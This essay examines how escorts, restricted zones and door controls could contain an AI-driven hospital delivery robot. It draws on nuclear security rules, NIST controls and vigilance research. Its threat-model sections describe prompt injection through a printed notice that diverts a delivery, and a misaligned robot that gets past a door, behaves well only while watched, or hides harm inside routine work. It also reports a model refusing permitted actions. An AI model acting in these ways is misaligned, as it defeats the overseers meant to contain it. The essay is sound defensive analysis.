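# Human escorts, restricted zones and door controls as ways to contain AI systems

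## What it means to contain an AI system by controlling where it can go

In AI safety, containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Much of the work on containment concerns software, such as which files a program may open and which networks it may use. Physical access control is an older practice that uses rules, barriers, credentials and people to control who or what may enter a space. A hospital can lock a room, declare part of a building off limits, or have staff escort a visitor, and it can apply the same controls to a machine.

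Two kinds of AI system are relevant here. Embodied AI senses and acts through a machine with a body, such as a wheeled or humanoid robot. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place it where classical robotics meets agentic AI (software that pursues a task through a series of its own actions), and they concede that the term is partly a marketing device. Facility-based AI runs on computers in a building and acts through networks, equipment or staff, without moving itself. For AI agents that operate research instruments, which are one example, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that every requested action pass through controls independent of the model, such as limits on how far a part may travel and interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds. These controls don't govern movement through a building,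 but like a locked door, they are separate from the system they limit.

### A hospital robot and a room it must not enter

A hospital might use a wheeled robot with an arm to carry samples between its laboratory and its pharmacy. An AI model interprets the robot's instructions and chooses its actions. A fleet server, the computer that coordinates the hospital's robots, assigns the trips and sends the routes. The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, roughly the speed of a brisk walk. It may use the corridors and lifts on its route, but it must stay out of the server room, where its arm could pull a cable or press a switch.

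The robot in this example is invented, but most of its parts exist. In November 2026, a robot called THEO was carrying samples to the laboratories of the university hospital in Sherbrooke, Quebec. According to Infobae's *Un hospital de Canadá incorpora un robot autónomo para agilizar los análisis* (2026), THEO has a robotic arm, locked compartments and an electronic credential (a digital counterpart of a staff badge) that lets it open automatic doors and operate the lifts unaided. Bossé (2026), in *THEO, le nouveau robot du CHUS*, reports that the robot ran its routes without samples from July to October, that a single THEO now serves certain routes, and that employees still carry the fragile and urgent samples. Stickers on the floor show where it has to stop. The pilot project is planned to grow to four robots by the summer of 2027. These accounts call THEO autonomous but don't describe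 the software that steers it, so the AI model in the example is an assumption. The fleet server has a closer parallel in University of Waterloo's *System created for autonomous robot helpers in busy hospitals* (2026), which describes robots that receive their control actions from the cloud while ceiling sensors track what happens around them.

The speed deserves a second look. Larocque, Nourissat and Rhainds (2025), in *Robots mobiles autonomes pour le transport de charges lourdes en milieu hospitalier*, describe a meal-delivery robot that researchers limited to 0.5 metres per second in a care home. Most of the people interviewed found that speed appropriate, though it frightened one resident. The hospital robot goes three times as fast, and part of its stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the formula

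d = vτ + v²/(2b) + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, b the deceleration and m a safety margin. With the values from Or's own worked example (0.25 seconds, 1.6 metres per second squared, 0.2 metres), the care-home robot would need about 0.4 metres to stop and the hospital robot about 1.3. That is with the robot's own sensors triggering the brake. A person who first has to notice that something is wrong adds to the distance.

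### Subject, rule and mechanism

Access control has three parts: a subject that requests a resource, a rule that determines whether to grant the request, and a mechanism that enforces the decision. When a delivery robot arrives at a hospital pharmacy, the robot is the subject and the pharmacy is the resource. The rule might admit any robot with a delivery assigned to it, and the mechanism is the lock. Any of these parts can fail while the others work. The rule may be too permissive, an impostor may use the robot's stolen credential, or someone may prop the door open.

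The three physical measures combine rule and mechanism in different ways. A restricted zone is an area that the robot may not enter, or may enter only under stated conditions. It is mostly a rule, so it needs something else to enforce it, such as the robot's own navigation software or a wall. A door control keeps a door or lift shut to anything without a valid credential. It is mostly a mechanism, and its effectiveness depends on which credentials open the door. An escort is an authorised person who stays with the robot, watches it, and can stop it or call for help. The escort supplies some of both by judging whether the robot is where it should be and acting on that judgment.

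A rule about where a machine may go differs from a rule about avoiding accidents, and it is easy to run the two together. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, separate them formally. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a an action. A safety policy S(s, a) takes the value 1 if the action is safe in that state and 0 if it is not. A mission M comes with a set Π_M(s, t), which contains the actions that the mission authorises in state s at time t. The action is authorised when

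a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

and a whole trip is authorised only if every action in it is. Nothing makes the two tests agree.

In their example, an operator authorises a hospital delivery robot to carry a medicine package from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 has closed and packages should go to Station 103, so its language model changes the plan. The robot can drive to Station 103 without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit, but it has still departed from its authorised mission. It could also drive into the server room without a collision, so collision sensors alone can't contain it.

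The rule also has to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that an approval specify the robot's configuration, its tools and loads, its workspace, how close it comes to people and who supervises it. It rejects labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad. Evidence gathered with one gripper or in one workspace does not carry over to another. On this view, a hospital that tested its robot in two corridors with an escort has no evidence yet about a third corridor, or about the same two corridors without the escort.

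### Three ways into the server room

The robot might enter the server room because something malfunctioned, because an outsider took control of it, or because the AI model exceeded its authorised task without instruction. These dangers need separate treatment because a measure that works well against one may do little against another.

The evidence is strongest for malfunction. The difficult cases are what Or calls silent failures, in which a system keeps working, with apparent confidence, from a wrong picture of the world. An out-of-date map can cause one. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test of robots controlled by language models, the model tried to take a wheeled robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Later it moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and drove off the edge. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation in which a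 language model directed a crew of robots while the researchers injected faults. Without a separate layer to enforce the rules, the model issued the rule-breaking step in all eight fault missions, and a robot moved in six of them. Given a corrupted coordinate, a model in this position would estimate a location from the surrounding text and send the rover anyway.

A robot that is merely malfunctioning does not look for a way around an obstacle. A locked door will stop it unless its credential opens that door, and an escort who sees it turn the wrong way has a reasonable chance of intervening. A zone that exists only on the robot's own map is weaker protection against this kind of failure, because if the robot's estimate of its position is wrong, so is its estimate of where it is relative to the zone.

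An attacker trying to take over an AI system can choose when and how to do it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and catalogues methods of attack, including false sensor signals, hidden triggers planted in a model, prompts that bypass its safety rules, and corrupted memory. Some of these papers study purely digital systems, so the count overstates how much has been tried on actual robots. Still, Perlo and colleagues cite research in which commercially available robots, including four-legged ones, inherited the weaknesses of the language models that control them. Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attack trials on two language models acting as robot planners, which followed the planted change of mission in 109 trials. They call the results preliminary and have not yet connected the planners to a robot simulator.

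Whoever takes over the hospital robot also gets its credential, which opens every door the robot can open. Worse, if the fleet server stores both the map of restricted zones and the list of doors the robot may open, an intruder on that server can alter both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats two safeguards. An escort has the advantage of not depending on the server. But in the case of the notice about Station 103, an escort who knows only that the robot delivers medicine would see it travel at a proper speed to a proper nurse station, and would have no reason to stop it.

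The last danger is a system that exceeds its task on its own initiative. Perlo and colleagues class misaligned behaviour as accidental harm, alongside hardware faults, which makes sense for a catalogue of injuries. For containment it should be treated separately, because a system that can plan can also plan ways around a barrier. It might wait by the server room until a technician comes out, ask a passing nurse to hold the door, or turn the handle with its arm. A door that reliably stops a lost robot may not stop a misaligned one, and a zone that the model itself is supposed to respect offers the least protection.

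It is hard to say how likely this is with present robots, and documented cases of a physical robot doing it are hard to find. The nearest evidence is *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), in which four language models directed a humanoid robot through 40 sessions of 100 turns each, nearly all in text with synthetic sensor readings. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to keep to its safety limits four times in five sessions when it had the full conversation. More often, it refused actions that the rules allowed, about 14 times a session. The paper treats such errors as a form of hallucination. That makes them closer to malfunctions than to signs of a robot with its own plans, so they are weak evidence that robots have such plans.

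### Why the question has become practical

The care-home robot that Larocque and colleagues describe could already work lifts and electronic doors in a 2021 study. Perlo and colleagues single out a newer kind of controller, models that turn images and written instructions directly into movement. They expect these models could bring sudden jumps in what robots can do and where people use them.

Their paper is mainly about whether the law is ready for embodied AI systems. It compares physical, informational, economic and social risks with existing rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The rules cover physical and informational risks most, but they find large gaps even there. Certification is easier for cars, which usually stay on roads, than for a machine that might enter a home, a shop or a school. Few benchmarks test the safety of embodied systems. Rules on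 monitoring after deployment are vague and sometimes conflict. For example, by their account, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires operators to keep data on safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months.

Perlo and colleagues quote the Machinery Regulation as requiring that a machine not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". They would add mandatory certification before deployment, with a document for each system stating the settings its makers designed it for. Lawmakers could then confine the system to those settings, perhaps with remote identification of the kind that drones already broadcast. These rules would define where a robot may operate but not how to keep it there, and the recommendations do not include escorts, doors or badges. The paper comes closest to escorts in its account of European drone law, which requires the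 pilot of a non-autonomous drone to keep it in sight at all times.

Perlo and colleagues also consider the objection that the robots would be safe if developers made language models safe. They reply that physical presence creates its own hazards, which safety work on the model alone would miss. Containment gives another reason to doubt this objection. A lock on the server room is there in case the model turns out to be unsafe, so it would be odd to leave the room unlocked because the model has behaved well.

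Little of this has been measured. Larocque and colleagues, at a hospital technology-assessment unit in Quebec, looked for data on how heavy-load transport robots affect the safety of patients, visitors and staff who do not handle the loads, and found none. These were conventional hospital robots without language models.

There is less evidence on escorts. No study was found that tests human escorts as containment for a modern AI-driven robot. The search for recent studies was a single query of one preprint server for papers since June 2025. None of its eight results appears to test an escort, though a study may exist elsewhere. Without one, the case for or against escorts has to rely on evidence about human visitors at secure sites and experiments with older machines, and applying either to the hospital robot requires inference.

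*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, suggests what a proper test would have to examine. It argues that meaningful control requires a supervisor who is not only present but also understands what the system can and cannot do, receives usable information, and has the authority and time to intervene. Where the machine moves faster than people can react, protective functions must work automatically. By this standard, a porter who does not know the hospital robot's destination, or cannot stop it, lacks meaningful control even if he walks beside it.

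## What a human escort does, step by step

US nuclear power plants must follow an unusually explicit list of escort duties. The list is in 10 CFR 73.55 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, which aims to prevent sabotage of the reactor core and spent fuel. Each plant has a protected area behind a controlled perimeter. Inside it are vital areas, such as the control room and the spent fuel pool, so anyone heading for vital equipment must pass at least two barriers. Regulators wrote the rule for people and vehicles with drivers, so applying it to a hospital robot is an analogy. The rule also shows only what regulators require, which is weaker evidence than a count of what escorts have caught.

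### An escort in place of a background check

The plant grants regular staff unescorted access to the protected area after checking their identity, credit history and criminal record and having a psychologist or psychiatrist assess them. Colleagues and supervisors then watch for changes in their behaviour. Visitors go through none of this and have an escort instead.

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was writing the current version of its access rules, a commenter proposed that plants refuse even escorted entry to anyone about whom they held damaging information. The NRC (2009) rejected the idea because plants would have had to investigate every visitor in full to be safe from penalties, which would "undermine the entire purpose behind having the ability to escort visitors on site". Escorting lets a plant that doesn't know whether a visitor is trustworthy pay for supervision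 instead of an investigation. A more recent proposal, the NRC's *modernizing security requirements* (2026), would similarly let companies building reactors escort construction workers instead of enrolling them in a fitness-for-duty programme.

Escorts are mostly for people who seldom visit and about whom the plant knows nothing bad. The plant must turn away anyone listed as currently barred from access in the industry's shared databases, even with an escort. An outsider who needs frequent or extended unescorted access must pass the same checks as staff, and then gets a badge showing that no escort is necessary.

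For a robot, the nearest thing to a background check is testing. A hospital with a new robot knows little about how the AI model will behave in its corridors, and an escort can accompany the robot for the first weeks, until the hospital knows more. The limits on escorting people seem to apply to robots too. A hospital should not admit a robot that has already driven into a forbidden room at another hospital just because a porter will walk beside it. If the robot is going to make forty trips a day for years, the hospital needs to test it properly at some point.

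### The duties and their equivalents for a robot

Most of what the nuclear rule requires for each visitor has an obvious equivalent for the hospital robot.

| Duty at the nuclear plant | Equivalent for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Check a government identity card with a photo or physical description | Check the serial number and the software version |
| Enter the visitor's name, date, time, purpose, employer, citizenship and host in a register | Log the robot, its owner, the trip, the load and the person receiving it |
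| Issue a badge that clearly shows the need for an escort | Fit a sign or light with the same meaning |
| Escort the visitor at all times in protected and vital areas | Stay with the robot from its dock until it returns |
| Use trained escorts who hold unescorted access themselves | Use a trained porter who may enter every room within the robot's reach |
| Give the escort a timely way to reach security | Give the porter a radio that also works in lifts and basements |
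| Make sure the escort has a general knowledge of any work the visitor does, and reports threatening behaviour | Tell the porter the load, the destination and the deadline, and whom to call |
| State in the security plan how many visitors one escort may take | State how many robots one porter may take |

A robot's identity is harder to check than a person's. A photograph shows who a visitor is, and that person's character will probably be much the same next week. The NRC's 2009 rule requires a new psychological assessment only every five years, and only for certain critical jobs. A serial number shows which robot has arrived, but the robot's behaviour comes from software that its maker can replace overnight. The robot a porter escorted on Monday may behave differently on Tuesday, so approval has to depend on the software version too.

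Plants also search visitors and vehicles before entry, including each vehicle's cab, engine compartment, undercarriage and cargo area. A porter should search a robot's compartments too, because someone could use a locked drawer to get something into a laboratory. The porter can't inspect the robot's AI model this way.

The badge is cheap and would work well for robots, since it lets anyone in the building notice a missing escort. A nurse who meets a robot marked "escort required" with nobody beside it knows that something is wrong. New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), which publishes a security manual for government agencies, uses a list for a similar purpose. Under GCSB's *Escorting Uncleared Personnel*, agencies should display the names of everyone entitled to be in a TOP SECRET area without an escort, inside the area and out of sight from the outside. A hospital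 laboratory could put up a list of the robots allowed in alone.

Plants under the nuclear rule may issue keys, passwords and similar devices only to people who have unescorted access and need them for their work, so the escort opens the doors for a visitor. The hospital robot, however, has its own electronic credential. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states in its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, that people with permanent physical access credentials "are not considered visitors". By that definition, a hospital that gives its robot a permanent credential removes it from the class that needs an escort, perhaps without anyone deciding to. It would be better to switch the credential off while the robot is under escort and let the porter open the doors, so that an intruder who took over the robot could not use the credential to open them.

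Deciding which doors a porter's badge should open involves a trade-off. The nuclear rule requires escorts to hold unescorted access to every area where they will do escort duty. That isn't quite enough for escorting a robot, because the porter may need to follow it into a room where neither of them was supposed to go. If the robot gets into the server room and the porter's badge doesn't open the door, the robot has no escort in the place where one matters most. But giving every porter access to the server room increases the number of people who can enter it.

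The rule leaves each plant to state its own ratio of visitors to escorts. Visitors can move as a group, but delivery robots usually need to go to different places, so a porter who must keep each robot in sight can take only one. If each of the four robots planned for the hospital in Sherbrooke needed an escort on every trip, four employees would have to walk with them, and those employees could carry the loads themselves.

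One way around this is to have the robot call for a person only when it needs one. *Physical AI* describes such a method, ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help when its situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by disagreement among several copies of its control policy, and risk by a learned estimate of the chance that the task will fail. Thresholds keep the number of requests within a set limit on human time. But the risk estimate does not cover physical harm, and a robot that is confidently wrong about its location may detect nothing novel or risky in the server room and so would not call. For containment, it is safer to require an escort at all times.

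A porter who goes off duty halfway through a delivery should hand the robot over to a named person. NIST has a similar control for moving tapes, drives and paper records outside secure areas. It requires an identified custodian throughout the journey, but custody may pass from one person to another as long as it is always clear who holds it.

### When the rules require an escort, and what the escort guards

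The nuclear rule leaves no discretion about when to escort, but NIST lets organisations decide much of this themselves. Its control PE-2(3) limits unescorted access to a building that houses a computer system to people with whatever clearance, authorisation or need the organisation specifies, and people who lack it must be escorted by someone who has it. PE-3(d) requires organisations to escort visitors and control their activity in circumstances that each organisation defines. A hospital could list only "contractors in the server room" and comply fully while its robot went everywhere alone. GCSB is as strict as the nuclear rule, and people not on the unescorted access list may enter a TOP SECRET area only if a log records the visit and someone on the list escorts them.

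The NIST and New Zealand rules exist mainly to protect information, so the escort also has to limit what visitors see. GCSB wants supervisors to make sure that visitors see nothing above their clearance or outside their need to know. With a human visitor, an escort can manage this by walking on the far side of a screen or noticing where the visitor is looking. A hospital robot's cameras may take in every monitor and whiteboard on the route. The porter can watch where the robot goes but cannot tell which images it keeps or sends over its network connection. In the NRC's 2009 rule, the section on access authorisation does not cover what the agency calls escorted digital access, and a separate section deals with cyber security.

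Records can make up for some of what an escort misses. NIST lists suspicious patterns to look for in a building's access logs, such as entry outside normal hours, repeated visits to unusual areas, unusually long stays and doors opened out of sequence. All of these also apply to robots, but reviewing the logs only helps after the event.

### Vehicles and the two-person rule

A robot is arguably closer to a vehicle than to a visitor. Under the nuclear rule, a vehicle inside the protected area must have either a driver with unescorted access or an escort. A robot that steers itself has no driver in the ordinary sense, so it probably needs an escort. It seems reasonable to count the remote supervisor at the fleet desk as the driver if the supervisor steers the robot or at least watches every trip, but much less so if the supervisor has a dozen robots on a map and looks up when one raises an alarm.

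The rule is also stricter about escorting vehicles than about escorting people. A visitor's escort needs a way to reach security promptly. A vehicle's escort must have continuous communication with security and be trained and qualified under a separate programme for people with security duties. If the vehicle carries hazardous material, the escort must be an armed member of the security force. When nobody is using a vehicle, someone must take out the key or otherwise disable it. For the hospital, this suggests that the level of escort should depend on the load, with controlled drugs escorted more closely than bed linen, and that a parked robot should not be able to start moving by itself.

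The two-person rule addresses a different risk, that the trusted person may be the danger. If a plant has credible information about a threat, it must make sure that nobody is alone in a vital area and that the people there keep each other in sight. Plants that store fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, apply a similar rule around the spent fuel pool whenever anyone needs the equipment that moves the fuel. Similarly, an operator in one of the plant's two alarm stations cannot unlock a door to a protected or vital area without the agreement of the operator in the other.

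A porter with a robot counts as one person under a two-person rule. The robot might record what the porter does, but it can't be relied on to object, and a dishonest porter could use it, for example, by sending it into a room and blaming a malfunction. Any area of the hospital that needed two people before the robot arrived still needs two, one of whom may also act as the escort.

### What a robot escort needs in addition

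An escort at a nuclear plant mainly watches the visitor and reports trouble by radio. Armed responders deal with attackers, and the plant must have at least ten of them available at all times. Much of the escort's value probably comes from deterrence. The visitor has given a name, an employer and a host, and knows that someone is watching and that there are penalties for misbehaving.

None of that deters the robot itself, but a register entry can still deter people such as the manufacturer or a technician tempted to skip a test. It also gives investigators a record to work from. An AI model capable of planning might conceivably behave well while a porter is present and differently afterwards, though this is speculative for present robots. If it happened, the weeks of escorted trips would give the hospital false confidence.

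The robot may also be too strong to hold back. Suppose it weighs 150 kilograms with its load. To halt it by hand from 1.5 metres per second within half a metre, the porter would need an average force of

F = mv²/(2d) = 150 × 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 340 newtons

which is roughly the effort of lifting 34 kilograms. That assumes the motors have stopped pushing. Calling for help is too slow as well, because in a ten-second radio call the robot covers 15 metres. It may move its arm faster than the porter can follow. A robot escort therefore needs some equipment and powers that the nuclear rule does not give to a visitor's escort.

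An escort's most important tool is a stop device that works independently of the robot's AI. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a small real example from workshops with dancers and robot arms. One person ran the software from a console, and another watched the robot with her hand over a red button that cut its power. In a recorded session from February 2024, the arm turned quickly towards a dancer's legs. About two seconds later it was close to the dancer's thigh, and the button operator pressed the button, which stopped the robot. A second dancer nearby had a separate robot with its own button operator. A single episode can't show how often such a person would react in time, but the division of labour is right for an escort because the button operator could stop the robot without relying on the software or needing the software operator's agreement.

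Cutting the power brings a wheeled hospital robot to rest, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, put a small humanoid in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres with conventional safety equipment: an emergency stop button, a light curtain that detects anyone crossing the open side, a safety controller and a radio link. This kind of equipment has very low rates of dangerous failure. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, the rates are 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for the parts that detect a stop request and 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the parts that process it, or together about one dangerous failure in 170 million hours. Two switches then cut the power. The humanoid instead has to bring itself to a balanced standstill using its own control policy, on an onboard computer without a safety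 rating, so Ding and colleagues could give no such figure for this final stage.

If the hospital replaced its wheeled robot with a humanoid, the porter's button would send a request to the robot's own software instead of cutting the power. The stop might still be partly independent of the AI model that chooses the robot's tasks, because a separate program may keep the robot upright, and a mistake in one need not affect the other. But an intruder who controlled the whole onboard computer could defeat both.

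Other features of their design would suit a porter's button on any robot. The robot stands still when the radio link fails, so a flat battery in the porter's handset would halt the trip instead of removing the protection without anyone noticing. After any stop, the robot stays still until a person clears the cause and resets the system. Designers also have to consider where the robot stops, and the porter needs some way to move it if it stops in a fire door or halfway into a lift.

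The porter also needs to know the intended route, and that information should come from a source other than the robot. When the printed notice diverted a delivery from Station 101 to Station 103, a screen on the robot would have shown Station 103 as the destination, and the porter would have seen the robot following its altered plan correctly. A slip of paper from the pharmacist reading "Station 101, before 14:30" would have exposed the change. The slip would also work if someone had broken into the fleet server, because it never passed through the server.

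The porter must also have authority to end the task. Under the nuclear rule, an escort reports suspicious behaviour and others decide what to do about it, but a porter has no time to ask when a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second. Formal authority may not be enough. In the dance workshop, the operator who pressed the red button said "sorry" straight afterwards, although a member of the audience remarked that the robot had come very close. A porter might hesitate if every stop delays a ward's medicine and nine in ten turn out to be unnecessary. Hospitals that want porters to press the button will have to accept many needless stops without complaint.

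*Physical AI* points out that handing control to a person takes time, and if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a way to wait safely. A hospital could apply this by having the robot stop automatically a few metres before the server room and continue only when the porter confirms.

### Harm in plain sight

An escort is more useful against malfunction than against the other two dangers, because a lost robot doesn't try to hide its mistake. The porter still has to know where the robot should be going, pay attention and react in time.

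A porter protects less consistently against an outsider who has taken over the robot. The porter doesn't depend on the fleet server, and standing next to the robot makes it harder for anyone to tamper with it by hand. But the intruder can choose actions that look ordinary, or use the robot only to film. A system that exceeds its task without instruction might do the same. The porter could stop the robot from turning the handle of the server room door, but would have much more trouble preventing harmful actions that look like part of its normal work.

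Suppose the robot reaches the laboratory and puts a tray of blood samples in the wrong rack, the one for samples awaiting disposal. Placing samples in racks is its job, and it does so smoothly and at the right time. Its movements look normal, so a porter who watched the whole time would still miss the error.

The nuclear rule partly addresses this by requiring escorts to be "generally knowledgeable" about a visitor's work. An escort with that knowledge would probably notice a painter opening an electrical cabinet, but not an electrician connecting the wrong cable. NIST sets a higher standard in its control on dual authorisation for wiping or destroying data. Both people must have enough technical expertise to judge whether the proposed action is correct, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A laboratory technician would meet that standard for the rack, but would have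 little time left for the laboratory if they accompanied every delivery. To save the technician's time, the porter could watch the corridors and the technician could check the samples on arrival, before anything irreversible happens to them.

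## How well an escort watches and how fast one can stop a machine

When the hospital robot turns towards the server room, it keeps moving while the porter works out what is happening, presses the stop button and waits for the brakes to respond. With these delays in place of the robot's own sensing delay, and no safety margin, the earlier stopping formula becomes

d = v(t_notice + t_act + t_link) + v²/(2a)

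where t_notice is the time the porter takes to notice the error, t_act the time to press the button and t_link the delay before the brakes respond. As before, v is the speed, and a is the deceleration. As an illustration, suppose that the porter needs 1.0 second to notice and 0.5 seconds to press, that the link takes 0.2 seconds, and that the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second,

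d = 1.5 × (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2) + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 2.55 + 0.75 = 3.3 metres

If the porter is chatting to a nurse and takes five seconds longer to notice, the robot travels another 7.5 metres, for a total of 10.8 metres. Better brakes would hardly help, because braking accounts for only 0.75 metres of that.

Even 3.3 metres can be too far, because a door may be only a metre or two to the side of the robot's route. An alert porter could fail to stop a passing robot from turning into an open server room. This is a little pessimistic, since the robot would probably slow down to turn. The porter has much better odds if the robot takes a wrong corridor 20 metres from the server room, because that leaves about 12 seconds to notice.

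Most of the evidence on how quickly people notice a machine's mistakes comes from people supervising automated cars. Like the porter, they watch a machine that usually gets things right and step in when it doesn't, but they do it sitting down and at much higher speeds.

### Why attention fades

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for a particular signal over a long period. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), research on vigilance began in the Second World War, when Mackworth studied why operators missed faint signs of submarines near the end of their watch.

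Automated driving seems to produce the same decline. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car for *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). By the end, people were reacting more slowly than at the start, and they were detecting 30% fewer hazards, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

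Rice University (2019) describes a follow-up in which 60 licensed drivers had to distinguish cars that had stopped safely at junctions from cars that had stopped dangerously. This task is closer to the porter's problem of telling a sensible detour from a wrong turn. Accuracy was about 88% at best in the first ten minutes, so even a fresh observer missed at least one hazard in eight. It fell by between 7 and 21% over 40 minutes.

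Researchers explain the decline in different ways. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that it happens because the task demands so much attention. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, emphasise instead that a driver with very little to do slips into a state of low mental demand and responds poorly when something happens. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* also points to monotony. If watching exhausts the porter, the hospital should lighten the task, but if it bores the porter, a second duty might help. Walking beside the robot is probably less monotonous than sitting in a simulator, but we can only guess whether that is enough to prevent the decline.

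Simulators may also exaggerate the problem, so evidence from real roads is useful. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Vigilance fell further with partial automation than in manual driving, and the results varied considerably between the cars, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. So the machine's design affects how well people watch it.

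Other findings are less clear. *Mind the road*, a simulator study that recorded brain activity, found no overall effect of time or driving mode, although responses slowed slightly over time under partial automation. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decline and the tasks in published driving experiments, and concluded that it is still an open question what vigilance means in real driving.

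The type of hazard probably matters too. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of various lengths, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a button if they saw a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how fast they detected imminent hazards. An obvious danger ahead seems to get people's attention as soon as they look back. A porter who looks up will probably react if the robot is about to hit a patient, but is less likely to react if it is rolling down the wrong corridor.

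A machine's reliability can also make its escort less watchful. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes automation complacency as inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The report cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. Operators are more likely to miss a failure when the system is more reliable. Some researchers consider the concept controversial, as *Survey of Human Models* notes, but the effect could arise simply because looking away from a reliable machine rarely has consequences. If the hospital robot makes forty trips a day and takes one wrong turn in a thousand trips, a porter who accompanies every trip will see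 an error about once every 25 working days.

Experiments have trouble reproducing those 25 days. For example, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines how drivers respond when automation fails silently, and every automated trial includes such a failure. Participants are also told to intervene if the car behaves unsafely. This is a sensible way to collect data, but people who meet a failure on every automated drive have good reason to keep watching. Results from experiments like this may therefore overstate how alert the porter would be.

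### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, sat in the driver's seat. This is the best-documented case of a human safety operator failing to intervene, because the car recorded its own data and a video of the operator, and the NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

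| Time | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds before impact | Drives at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each change | Still looking down |
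| 1.2 seconds | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Still suppressing braking | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

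The one-second suppression gave the system time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over. But the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash, but the operator had about one second. Police measured a braking deceleration of 0.92 g for this car and road. By the formula above, stopping from 43 mph at that rate takes about 21 metres. The pedestrian was less than 20 metres away when the operator looked up, so the car could not have stopped in time even if the operator had reacted instantly.

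Uber had little reason to doubt the operator based on her record. She had completed three weeks of training, driven this route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance in late 2017. The NTSB found no sign that fatigue or drugs had impaired her. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors, including the pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

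Much of the report concerns Uber's supervision of its operators. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which increased the operator's workload and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to watch. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use, and Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

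The NTSB acknowledged that the operator chose to watch television at the wheel, but it also called prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of complacency, and said of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task". The crash may therefore be relevant to ordinary lapses of attention as well as to misconduct. The 18 earlier cases support the NTSB's view to some extent, since infrequent checks would probably not have found so many if phone use had been very rare. A single crash can't show how often operators fail, but this one shows that a trained person within reach of the controls may do nothing until it is too late, and that their employer may not notice the problem beforehand.

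Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A hospital whose robot brakes too often in busy corridors shouldn't turn off the automatic stop on the grounds that a porter is there.

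### One supervisor and several robots

An escort walks with one robot, but a remote supervisor can watch several, which is an obvious reason for companies to prefer remote supervision and for lawmakers to allow it. A common estimate of how many robots one person can manage is fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

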